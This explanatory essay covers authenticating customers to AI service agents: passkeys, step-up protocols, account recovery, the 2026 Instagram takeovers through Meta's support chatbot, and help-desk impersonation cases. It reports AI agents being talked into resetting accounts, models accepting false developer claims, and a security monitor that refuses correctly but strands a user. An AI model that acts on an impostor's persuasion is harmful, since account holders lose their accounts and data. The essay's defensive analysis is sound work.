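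Suppose that one claimant in 1,000 is an impostor, that the check stops 90% of impostors and 10% of genuine customers, and that each wrongly stopped customer costs the company $7.80, Deloitte's average for a contact with a human agent. The check then pays for itself if the possible loss exceeds about $870. If a voice mismatch has raised the probability of an impostor to one in 88, as in the earlier example, the threshold falls to about $75. The percentages are only illustrations, and both thresholds would be higher if the customer's time were counted. But the gap between the thresholds shows why a company might approve a $200 payout in one conversation and ask for more evidence in another.

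Either the request itself or something about the conversation can trigger a step-up. The guideline by Temoshok and colleagues lists signals that a service may monitor during a session, including the speed and timing of activity, typing rhythm, location, and features of the device and network address. If these suggest fraud, the service should ask the customer to authenticate again, end the session or alert its staff. Most of the signals affect privacy, so the guideline requires an organization to include them in its privacy risk assessment.

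The company should put the rule in the software that controls the record or the money, because a model with access only to the conversation may have no record that someone changed the customer's phone number yesterday.

### App approval and passkeys

With in-app approval, the company sends a request to a phone where Maria has already signed in. The app shows what she is about to approve, such as the full new mailing address, and she confirms with a fingerprint or PIN. Making her type in a number from the agent, as described earlier, guards against careless taps, but an impostor could still persuade her to approve the wrong request.

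A passkey protects her better against fake websites. It is a pair of cryptographic keys that her device creates for one website. The company stores the public key, and the private key never goes to the company. A login has four steps:

1. The company's server sends a new random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser gives Maria's device the challenge and the name of the website it is connected to.
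3. Maria unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint or PIN.
4. The device signs the challenge with the private key for that website, and the server checks the signature with the public key.

If c is the challenge and k_w is the private key for website w, the response is

r = Sign(k_w, c).

Now suppose Maria follows a link to a convincing copy of the company's website at another address, w′. Her device has no key for w′, so she has no response to give. A one-time code lacks this protection, because she can type the same six digits into either site.

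A passkey therefore resists phishing even if Maria doesn't notice the fake. Temoshok and colleagues call the method verifier name binding, and give WebAuthn, a web login standard, as an example. They also accept channel binding, in which the signature covers an identifier for the encrypted connection. They consider this method more secure because it works even if an impostor has obtained a certificate in the real website's name.

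A passkey that requires a PIN or fingerprint can provide two factors in one step, since Maria needs both the device and the means to unlock it. Many passkeys sync across a person's devices, so she may still have hers after losing a phone. But these passkeys can't reach AAL3, because syncing lets the key leave the device.

In a website chat, Maria can use her passkey on the chat page itself, so the login and the chat share a session. If the passkey is on her phone and the chat is on her computer, she can scan a QR code with the phone. The first time the two devices are used together, the guideline also requires them to connect over a short-range wireless link, with a limit of 240 meters. This makes it harder for an impostor in another city to get their own computer logged in through Maria's phone.

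An ordinary phone call lacks that protection. Maria can't read out a passkey signature, so the company has to ask her to log in on a website or app and then connect the result to the call. The passkey shows that Maria logged in, but not that she is the caller. If an impostor is talking to the agent and persuades Maria to log in at the right moment, the company may attach her login to the impostor's call. A phishing-resistant login therefore doesn't make the whole phone check phishing-resistant. A company could close much of this gap by letting customers start the call from inside the app, in a session they have already authenticated.

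### Asking another system for a stronger login

The payment tool needs a way to refuse a request and explain what login would be enough. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, define a standard way to do this, also known as RFC 9470. It builds on OAuth, a common system in which software presents an access token, a piece of data that lets it use a service on someone's behalf. For Maria's payout, it would work like this:

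1. The agent's software asks the payment system for the payout and presents the token from her earlier login.
2. The payment system finds that the login was too weak or too old. It returns the error "insufficient_user_authentication", with the kind of login it will accept, the maximum age of that login, or both.
3. The agent's software sends Maria's browser to the login service with those requirements.
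4. Maria authenticates, and the login service issues a new token that records how and when she did so.
5. The agent's software repeats the request with the new token, and the payment system checks it again.

The system that holds the resource decides when a stronger login is required. Bertocci and Campbell give the example of a shop whose purchasing system requires one above a certain value and estimates that threshold itself, using logic that the login service can't access. The model doesn't need access to that logic either, and can tell Maria that the payout needs another login.

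Under the step-up standard, each system lists the authentication methods it accepts. The standard doesn't define a universal ranking of methods, so a company has to decide whether, for example, approval in its app is as good as a passkey. It can also set requirements that its customers have no way to meet. If the login service can't provide the requested method, Bertocci and Campbell recommend that it return an error rather than a weaker token, which the payment system would also reject.

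If a payment system requires a stronger login for some customers than for others, an impostor who is refused can still learn which accounts are especially valuable. A conversational agent could make this worse by explaining why an account has special protection.

RFC 9470 sends the customer to a login page through a browser, which suits a chat better than a phone call. For a call, the company can use Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which is designed for customers who use a service on one device and authenticate on another. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter et al., 2021) gives as its first example a call center agent who wants to authenticate a caller.

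The agent's software sends the login service something that identifies Maria, such as her account number, and can specify the kind of login required. The login service returns a reference number and contacts Maria on her phone. Once she authenticates and consents, the agent's software gets the result directly from the login service, either by checking repeatedly, by waiting for a notice that the result is ready, or by having the service send it. The result doesn't pass through the conversation, so nothing the caller says can change it.

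CIBA has three optional features that matter on a phone line:

- **Binding message:** a short text or number that appears on both devices, so that the customer can see that they belong to the same transaction. On a call, the agent would have to read it out.
- **User code:** a secret that the customer must give before the login service will contact her phone. This keeps a stranger who knows only her account number from flooding her with requests.
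- **Requested expiry:** a time limit that the agent's software can ask for, so that a request doesn't remain open long after the call ends.

The binding message helps only if Maria compares it, so the company would do better to have her type it into the app. Entering the user code on a keypad would keep it out of the transcript.

The two standards can probably work together, since Fernandez and colleagues use the same field as RFC 9470 to name acceptable kinds of login. The payment system could refuse the payout and state which kind of login it requires, and the agent's software could copy that requirement into a CIBA request to Maria's phone. But under CIBA, the login service ultimately chooses the method, so the payment system still has to check which method was used.

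### How long the stronger login lasts

A login that was good enough for one payout shouldn't open the account to payouts all day. Suppose Maria authenticates at 9:00 and asks for a payout at 9:40, and the payment tool accepts logins up to 300 seconds old. The tool compares the current time with the time of her last login:

9:40 − 9:00 = 2,400 seconds > 300 seconds.

If the customer's last login is too old, the service asks for a new one. Software can renew a token without involving the customer, but under RFC 9470 the recorded login time stays the same, so renewal doesn't make an old login look recent. Temoshok and colleagues prohibit services from treating a token alone as a sign that the customer is still present, because it may remain valid long after the customer has left.

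The conversation can continue after the five minutes run out. The agent's software can keep the ordinary token for routine questions and use the stronger one only for the payout. If it didn't keep the ordinary token, Maria might have to log in again just to ask about her thermostat. Bertocci and Campbell describe keeping both tokens when the stronger one is short-lived. The company can also make each approval valid for one action, with the amount and destination fixed, so that an approved refund of $80 can't become one of $800.

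### Rules for payments

For payments, the law may require strong authentication. With some exemptions, the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, as adopted in 2015, requires payment providers to use two different kinds of evidence when someone accesses a payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or takes any other remote action that carries a risk of fraud. For remote electronic payments, the authentication must also be linked to a specific amount and payee.

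These duties apply to a bank's agent that sends a customer's money, but not in the same way to an electricity company that sends a refund, because Maria is the one being paid. According to the directive's preamble, telephone orders also don't need the same level of protection. The preamble was written long before AI voice agents that connect directly to payment systems, and it's unclear whether a payment through one should count as a telephone order. A bank would be safer to ask for approval in its app, which satisfies the duties even if the payment doesn't count as a telephone order.

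The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* adapts CIBA for financial services, including payments that a customer authorizes at a shop terminal or fuel station. A bank that follows this technical profile gets a standard way to request approval on a customer's phone, but must still check what evidence its regulator requires.

### When the strong evidence is lost

All of this assumes that Maria still has her phone or passkey. If she has lost them, she needs account recovery, and the company must verify her without the evidence it normally uses, which makes recovery an attractive target. If one impostor in a million can get past the passkey but one in 50 can get past recovery, impostors will use recovery, and the passkey adds little to the account's overall security.

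Customers are best protected when they need account recovery less often. In their guideline, Temoshok and colleagues recommend that services encourage customers to keep at least two separate means of authentication. Replacing a forgotten password doesn't count as recovery if the customer can still authenticate in another way. For customers who can't, the guideline recognizes four general recovery methods.

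| Method | How it works | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Saved recovery code | The customer stores a long random code offline, usually from enrollment | None stated; the code works once |
| Issued recovery code | The service sends a code or secure link to a recovery address on the account | 10 minutes by text or voice, 24 hours by email, 21 days by post within the contiguous US (30 elsewhere) |
| Recovery contact | A trusted person receives a code and passes it on | Up to 24 hours longer than an issued code |
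| Repeated identity proofing | The customer repeats some of the identity checks from when the account opened | None stated |

One recovery code or recovery contact is enough to recover an account that supports only AAL1 and has no identity proofing. For an account that supports AAL2, the customer must supply two codes obtained by different methods, supply one code plus an authenticator that still works, or repeat the identity proofing. Maria could, for example, combine a printed code with one the company emails her.

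Each method depends on something the company and customer arranged in advance. Before a service adds a new recovery address, it must send a confirmation code there and get the correct code back. This confirms only that the person can receive messages at that address. An impostor could do the same with their own address, so an agent should not accept a new one from someone who can't authenticate.

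Temoshok and colleagues also allow services to use a method of their own, such as "interaction with a CSP agent", where the CSP is the organization that manages the customer's authenticators. They probably meant a human agent. The service must base any such method on a documented risk analysis, which would need to be extensive if the agent were a language model.

Services must notify the account holder, or someone she has chosen, of every recovery. They must support at least two notification addresses for each account and send the notice to all of them except postal addresses. They must also send it by post in certain cases, such as when the only other address is the one that received the recovery code, because an impostor who controls that address could delete the notice. The notice must explain what to do, and whom to contact, if the recipient didn't request the recovery.

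A notice doesn't stop an impostor, but it can shorten the time they have. NIST accepts that recovery may involve long waits, and a company could use a wait to make its notices more effective. For example, it could restore Maria's access to her bills immediately but block payouts to new bank accounts for three days. This would inconvenience a genuine customer who needs the money, so the company might let her end the block by repeating the identity proofing.

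### The Instagram takeovers

In spring 2026, impostors took over Instagram accounts through a recovery system that used AI. Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026) reports that Meta, which owns Instagram, had introduced a support chatbot in March because users who lost access to their accounts had long had trouble reaching a human. The takeovers began on April 17, and Meta discovered them a little over six weeks later, on May 31, according to a filing with Maine's attorney general described in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*.

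404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* brought the takeovers to wide attention on June 1. The hijacked accounts included the Obama White House's dormant page and those of the retailer Sephora and the senior enlisted leader of the US Space Force. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* adds that many high-profile accounts were reportedly for sale afterward.

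Meta explained the weakness in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated June 5. A user who had lost access to an account could ask the tool, High Touch Support, to email a password reset link. The system failed to check that the email address matched the one on the account, so it sent links to unrelated addresses. Whoever received a link could set a new password.

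The Maine filing lists a total of 20,225 people. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that Meta notified "at least" that many, but the number is probably an upper limit on takeovers. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count of 37 users in that state an upper bound because some account holders may have reset their own passwords. Meta presumably used the same method for the total in the Maine filing. Meta also didn't know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at. They could have read private messages, dates of birth and contact details.

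#### A deceived chatbot or a missing check

Most press reports said the chatbot was tricked. Reuters reported that attackers "persuaded" it to reset credentials without verifying identity, and the experts it interviewed attributed the incident to prompt injection. Whittaker also writes that hackers tricked the chatbot, but says they did it simply by asking. Meta, however, said the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path" that failed to compare the email addresses.

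In both versions, someone could give an email address that wasn't on the account and receive the means to take the account over. The versions differ on which component failed and on what happened with the new address. Several outlets reported that the chatbot linked it to the account, whereas Meta describes only a reset link sent to the wrong address. Either would break NIST's rules for recovery addresses.

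The evidence for each explanation is limited. The hackers' screenshots and videos show what people typed and how the chatbot replied, but not which software was supposed to compare the addresses. Meta has access to the code and logs, but it also has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame its AI, and it declined to give Reuters more details.

Meta's explanation of the bug is probably correct, because it is specific and fits the reports that a plain request was enough. If so, "prompt injection" is a poor description, since the tool was meant to handle requests for reset links. But the claim that the tool worked properly is too generous. Meta itself opens its letter by describing a vulnerability in an "account recovery support tool", and users had no reason to care which code path contained it.

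Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". That criticism is valid under either version of events. The address should have come from the account record, or code should have compared it with the record before sending anything. As with the ServiceNow flaw, a model more likely to refuse suspicious requests would have been an unreliable substitute for the missing check.

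#### Accounts with two-factor authentication

Early reports conflicted on whether two-factor authentication protected people. Quartz (2026) reported that the flaw let attackers bypass it. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reported more narrowly that hackers could request password resets even on accounts with two-factor authentication.

According to the letter, an intruder with a new password could log in only if the account holder had not turned on two-factor authentication, and Meta counted only accounts without it as potentially affected. The hackers described the same limit, according to Krebs on Security's *Hackers Used Meta's AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (2026), and they had no obvious reason to understate what they could do. Impostors may therefore have been able to change the passwords of protected accounts, but apparently could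 not enter them. The total of 20,225 would not include such resets.

Krebs on Security notes that even a code sent by text message, the weakest second factor Instagram offers, would probably have been enough to protect an account. Text codes have the weaknesses described earlier, but the recovery system could replace the password without replacing the second factor, so one faulty check did not give full access to the account. NIST's rule for AAL2 accounts serves the same purpose by requiring a working authenticator or a second kind of evidence alongside a recovery code.

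#### The fix and its aftermath

Meta writes that on the day it identified the attacks, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path and canceled all reset links from it. It also required a security check for potentially affected accounts and told their owners to reset their passwords. Whittaker cites reports that takeovers were still happening a few days later, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's timeline unless intruders were using accounts they had already entered.

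When Meta wrote the letter, it had not yet made a permanent fix. It promised to add a proper comparison of email addresses before relaunching the tool, and it was reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms. It also still planned to send users a formal notice about the incident, though some already knew. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, wrote on X that she had received several reset requests and that her password had changed without her knowledge. She told Reuters that she regained her account in about five to ten minutes.

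Meta reported the incident to state attorneys general, but no lawsuit or regulatory action over it seems to have become public. The plaintiffs in an earlier class action, *Isgur v. Meta* (2024), allege the opposite failure, that Meta had cut its support staff and so did nothing for users who lost their accounts to hackers. They cite a March 2024 letter in which state attorneys general reported that complaints about account takeovers had risen by 270% to 740% in a year, presumably depending on the state. Disabling the tool in 2026 stopped impostors from using it, but it also left people who really had lost their accounts with one less way to recover them.

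## Should agents be barred from judging identity?

Meta responded to the Instagram takeovers by switching off the whole recovery tool. A company could instead keep its agent but bar the model from any part in deciding whether callers are who they claim to be. Whether such a ban makes sense depends on how much influence the model would otherwise have on that decision, and on who or what would decide in its place.

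### Four possible rules

At one extreme, the model decides who the caller is, and if it finds her convincing, the company's tools treat her as Maria Jensen. At the other, the model takes no part, and only the verifier's result counts. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a "broad consensus" that a model should not authorize its own actions, and treats the point as settled.

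There are two positions in between. The company could let the model's impression count for or against the caller, with software comparing the total to a fixed threshold. Or it could let the model lower trust in a caller but never raise it.

The odds calculation from earlier sections makes the differences exact. Let O be the odds that the caller is genuine before any check. The verifier's evidence multiplies those odds by E, and the model's own impression multiplies them by M. T is the minimum odds needed to grant the request.

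| Rule | Access opens if | Named advocates among the works cited here |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides | The model believes the caller | None |
| The model weighs the evidence | O × E × M ≥ T | None for identity; Bhatia and Neuman propose something similar for a user's intent |
| The model may only lower trust | O × E × min(M, 1) ≥ T | None; it follows from the argument below |
| The model takes no part | O × E ≥ T | Abbas and Xu; Meyer-Schoenherr and Lodzinski |

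Suppose one caller in 1,000 is an impostor, so that O is 999, and a payout requires odds of 100,000 to 1 that the caller is genuine. If one impostor in ten has a stolen record, a correct surname multiplies the odds by about 5, to about 5,000 to 1, which is not enough. If the caller also makes an excellent impression on the model and the company counts this as a factor of 30, the odds rise to about 150,000 to 1 and the payout goes through. If the model may only lower trust, the odds stay at about 5,000 to 1.

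In an earlier example, returning a one-time code multiplied the odds that a caller was genuine by 800. Here, that brings the odds to about 800,000 to 1, and the caller gets the payout. But if the conversation is unusual enough that the model assigns it a factor of 0.1, the odds fall to 80,000 to 1 and the agent asks for more evidence.

No company has to do this arithmetic during a call, but it shows that anyone who gets in under the lower-only rule would also have got in without the model, because min(M, 1) is never above 1. An impostor who completely fools the model only prevents it from lowering confidence in their identity.

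Some guidance already treats other warning signs this way. NIST lets systems use fraud signals to reduce the risk of a mistake but not to raise the assurance level. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that systems reduce access when they receive a signal of increased risk.

Abbas and Xu go further, writing that "model-generated dialogue must never create or modify identity or authorization state". Read strictly, this forbids lowering trust as well as raising it. A company could probably respect the rule's purpose by leaving the identity record alone and storing any suspicion flag from the model in a separate field. Meyer-Schoenherr and Lodzinski also insist that the verdict come from software, although in one of their designs the model picks the security questions from a list. "No part" therefore means no part in the verdict, and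 the model still conducts the conversation.

Bhatia and Neuman argue that nobody can verify, even afterward, whether an action matches what the user wants. They therefore propose that a system report an openly uncertain estimate and require more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse. Identity differs from intent in two ways. The caller either is Maria or isn't, and the company may find out when the real Maria complains, so it could partly measure how accurate the model's impressions are. But the company can also ask for a passkey, and there is no equivalent check for intent.

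### Why a good impression should not count

The strongest reason to bar agents from judging identity is that the caller supplies part of the model's input, and so can influence M directly. In Abbas and Xu's experiment, three of five models came to accept a false claim to be a developer. Even if an agent's impressions prove accurate when a company tests it on old calls, that mostly shows how it reacts to people who weren't trying to influence it. A voice system's false match rate has the same limitation.

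A model's answers also vary between runs. In Zhang and Yang's small test, the same impersonation worked on GPT-5.1 in three of five trials. If a model wrongly accepts an impostor in 5% of conversations, and each conversation is independent, an impostor who calls ten times has about a 40% chance of getting in at least once.

A model that always reacted the same way would avoid that problem but create another, because a story that worked once would work on every account. If 1,000 employees each have a 5% chance of believing a story, they will let in about 50 of 1,000 impostors who tell it. A perfectly consistent model would let in all of them or none. Real models are somewhere in between, so a company may have some of both problems. But the company can correct a model everywhere at once, whereas it has to retrain employees one by one.

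Decisions are also harder to audit when the model judges identity. Kasselman and colleagues want tamper-evident logs that record which agent acted, for whom, what it asked to do, what the system decided and any risk assessment that influenced the decision. A code check is easy to log because the code either matched or didn't. A log can also record that the model found a caller convincing, but an auditor who repeats the conversation may get a different verdict. The model's explanation may not help either. After accepting the false developer, for example, Llama described its own computer incorrectly.

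### When people do the checking

On many service lines, the realistic alternative to the model is a person, and people are also open to persuasion, inconsistent and hard to audit.

In August 2023, an intrusion at Clorox, the US maker of cleaning products, forced the company to take systems offline and process orders by hand. In July 2025, Clorox sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its IT help desk, for $380 million over the intrusion. According to The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, the complaint alleges that help-desk workers repeatedly reset passwords and multi-factor authentication in a single day without checking who was calling. They allegedly also changed the phone number for one employee's codes and never sent the emails that should have alerted the employee and a manager to the password reset.

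Clorox's procedure required workers to use a verification tool called MyID or, if it was unavailable, ask for the manager's name and the account's username. One worker instead replied, "So let me provide the password to you OK?", according to a transcript in the lawsuit quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025).

Cognizant says that Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", that it performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit continue. That ruling did not decide whether the remaining allegations are true.

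The Co-op, a British retail group, suffered a different failure in April 2025. Rob Elsey, its chief digital information officer, explains in the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the attackers impersonated a colleague and got that person's account reset by correctly answering several security questions. About an hour later, they began to misuse the account. The Co-op's defenses detected this within minutes, and the company stopped the attackers from deploying ransomware, but they still copied members' names, addresses and dates of birth.

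Marks & Spencer, another British retailer, estimated that an attack the same month would cost it £300 million in profit before insurance and other recoveries. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers got in through "sophisticated impersonation", partly involving a third party, and had the details of the person they claimed to be. He did not say that a help desk had reset a password, but King's College London's *How M&S responds to its cyber attack could have a serious impact* reports that a contractor's support desk apparently reset the password for an administrator's account.

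Taking the decision about identity away from a model or an employee helps only if the evidence that replaces their judgment is good. If Clorox's account is accurate, the workers skipped the check. A reset tool that required a result from the verifier would have stopped them, and would stop a model in the same position. At the Co-op, the impostor passed the check, and software that compared the same answers with the record would presumably have accepted them too.

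These cases can't show whether people are worse than models at judging identity. They show that help desk failures can be very costly, but not how often they happen, and calls in which an employee correctly refused an impostor rarely make the news. None of the studies cited here tested people and models on the same calls. A fair comparison would give both the same instructions, records and callers, including genuine customers who forget things, and count how many of those customers each turned away.

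### PolyAI's claim

PolyAI, which sells voice agents, claims that AI agents, unlike customer service staff, "are not susceptible to social engineering". It reasons that callers can't trick the agents by appealing to fear or sympathy, but offers no test results.

The claim is false as a general statement about language models. Some models accepted an impostor as a developer, and an assistant in Shapira and colleagues' study obeyed a stranger. The Instagram takeovers are weaker evidence, given Meta's explanation of the bug. None of this evidence is about PolyAI's product.

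The claim is more defensible if "AI agent" means the whole system. PolyAI describes an agent that asks callers set security questions under strict rules, and notes that companies can deny the model direct access to databases. Callers can't use sympathy to sway code that compares answers with a record. But a company can have the same code check the answers a human employee collects, so this is an argument for using the code, not for replacing people with models.

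PolyAI's main example also fits its advice poorly. Criminals bribed overseas customer service workers at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, for customers' data, then used it to try to defraud those customers. Nobody can bribe a language model, and replacing some of these workers with an agent could reduce the number of people with access to records. But the stolen data included names, birth dates and parts of Social Security numbers, and PolyAI recommends using this kind of personal information to authenticate callers.

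It considers this secure because two customers are unlikely to share the same combination of details, such as name and date of birth. That makes the combination good for identifying a customer, but not for authenticating the person who provides it.

### What the model's suspicion should do

A model that processes a whole conversation may detect things that the verifier can't, such as a caller contradicting herself about how long she has been a customer. Whether this evidence is worth using depends on what happens after the model detects it.

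Suppose 100 impostors and 999,000 genuine customers pass the ordinary check in a million calls. The model flags 30% of those impostors and 2% of those customers. As in the earlier example, an additional check stops 90% of impostors and 10% of genuine customers, and each customer stopped costs the company $7.80.

| What a flag leads to | Impostors stopped | Genuine customers stopped | Cost per impostor stopped |
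|---|---|---|---|
| Another check | 27 | 1,998 | $580 |
| Refusal | 30 | 19,980 | $5,200 |

The flag rates are guesses, but with any similar rates the company should respond to suspicion with another check rather than a refusal. The suspicion should also apply to the conversation, not the account. Otherwise, someone could make life difficult for Maria by calling in her name and behaving strangely.

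A model may flag some groups of genuine customers more often than others. Long pauses, slurred speech and a second voice in the background could mean that a fraudster is coaching the caller, or that the caller has had a stroke and her daughter is helping. The model may not be able to tell these apart, so the company should compare how often it flags genuine customers in different groups.

Another risk is that the company will come to rely on the model to flag suspicious users and accept weaker evidence elsewhere. Bhatia and Neuman similarly suspect that developers could be tempted to neglect initial checks if errors can be repaired easily and reliably. The lower-only rule is safe only if the ordinary check would be strong enough without the model.

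### Customers a strict rule could shut out

A strict rule is hardest on customers who can't supply the expected evidence, such as those who have no smartphone or whose speech the agent can't transcribe. Without the rule, a sympathetic employee or a model with some discretion might make an exception for them.

Bhatia and Neuman illustrate the general problem with an example. A user's AI assistant pays a deposit to hold a rental apartment, and the letting agency's AI agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated or decided to accept the demand. Bhatia and Neuman argue that designers are wrong to count this outcome as a success just because the system refused correctly.

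An identity check can lock people out in the same way, but the company's list of accepted evidence is a bigger cause than the ban on the model's judgment. A customer without a smartphone could use a printed recovery code or a code sent by post. Someone whose speech the agent can't transcribe could type in a chat window or use a keypad. When every automated method fails, the agent should transfer the customer to an employee who has a documented alternative procedure. Without one, the employee would have only sympathy to go on, which would bring back the problem that the rule was meant to solve.

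The company can also ask for less evidence when it can undo the action. Bhatia and Neuman want reversibility to be the main measure of risk. An electricity company might postpone a disconnection for two days on weak evidence, since it can easily cancel the postponement. It can't recover a payout that an impostor has spent, or take back Maria's address after giving it to a stranger.

### Calling for someone else

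Earlier, Maria could not get her mother's bill because the company had no record that she was allowed to act for her mother. If she had her mother's phone and papers, she could probably pass the checks as her mother, who might even have asked her to. But the verified session state would then contain the wrong name, and the company could not tell afterward which of them had changed the address.

It is better to authenticate Maria as herself and record what her mother allows her to do, such as seeing bills but not requesting payouts. Her mother can grant this permission while she can still authenticate. If she no longer can, Maria may need a legal document such as a power of attorney, and trained staff should check it before anyone updates the record. The agent then only has to read the record.

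AI assistants that contact a company for a customer raise the same issue. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes impersonation, in which an agent acts as the user and the service can't tell the difference, from explicit delegation, in which the agent's access token names both the user and the agent. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that if the agent reuses the user's own token, the service can't hold the right party accountable. An assistant that reads Maria's text messages and returns her one-time code is also impersonating her, even if she agreed to it.

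South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to make delegated authority verifiable:

1. Maria logs in to an identity provider, a service that confirms her identity to other companies.
2. She registers her assistant there, which may happen automatically when she creates it.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to her own identity token and the assistant's, and can state what the assistant may do and until when.
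4. The assistant presents the token to the electricity company, which verifies it before granting access.

The company thus learns that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represents and what that person has permitted. South and colleagues don't consider permissions in ordinary language reliable enough by themselves, so they suggest that a model translate Maria's wishes into formal rules for her to review. But under their design, she may have to log in to each service separately, and the identity provider could track which services her assistant uses.

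Kasselman and colleagues build on the same existing standards, and their token also names both parties. They recommend that the user approve the delegation with a phishing-resistant login such as a passkey, and they forbid giving the language model access to any credentials. Before a sensitive action, the assistant has to turn a "yes" in its chat window into an approval from the login service, for example through CIBA, the standard for approving requests on a separate device. They concede that CIBA doesn't fit well when the need for confirmation arises partway through a task.

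The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues was a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with its own draft, so the details may change. A larger gap appears when Maria's assistant passes part of the task to another agent. *AI Identity* reports that no standard format exists for recording this chain of delegation, and that a NIST project and industry guidance both describe this as an obstacle to adoption.

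Even a good record of permissions would not transfer the first agent's judgment. Bhatia and Neuman warn that a confidence score from another company, without the evidence behind it, can be worse than no score, because engineers may treat it as fact. If Maria's assistant reports that it is 95% sure she wants a payout, the electricity company should ignore that figure.

These designs rely on data that computers exchange, so they don't directly help an assistant that makes an ordinary phone call. "I'm calling for Maria Jensen" is an unverified claim whether it comes from a person or a program. The electricity company's agent can ask Maria herself to approve the request in the company's app.

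### Who should answer for a wrong decision

A company can't easily disown what its agent does. South and colleagues discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The airline lost because the chatbot was part of its digital infrastructure. The case didn't involve identity, but the same reasoning seems to apply if a company's agent gives an impostor access.

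The company should also be the one accountable to the customer when the agent lets in an impostor or locks her out. The company chooses the evidence and keeps the logs, and the customer can't inspect either. The company can then try to recover its losses from its supplier.

That may be difficult, as the Clorox suit suggests. Meyer-Schoenherr and Lodzinski say that ElevenLabs' platform does not natively support the authentication methods they describe, but that companies can add them by connecting their own systems. An AI supplier in that position could argue, as Cognizant does, that it provided only a narrow service. The contract should therefore name who builds the identity check, who tests it and who monitors it.

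Existing US law may help some customers. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, the parties to a transaction can agree on a security procedure. If one party ignores the procedure and misses an error that following it would have caught, the other party may be able to avoid the consequences of the error.

The doctrine of "apparent authority" could also work against customers who use AI assistants. It can make a person responsible for what their agent does if an outsider could reasonably believe the person had authorized it. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how this applies to AI. A signed delegation token would at least let the company check the limits of the assistant's authority, so it would have less reason to rely on appearances.

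Most of the rules in earlier sections restrict the evidence a company may accept, not who or what evaluates it. The US password rule for call records, for example, applies whether a person or a model takes the call.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to restricting the decision itself. With exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. One failed login probably doesn't qualify, but losing access to a bank account for weeks might. Barring the model from judging identity would not by itself satisfy that rule, because code that compares two numbers is also automated. A customer locked out by either the model or the code could need a person with the authority to review the decision.
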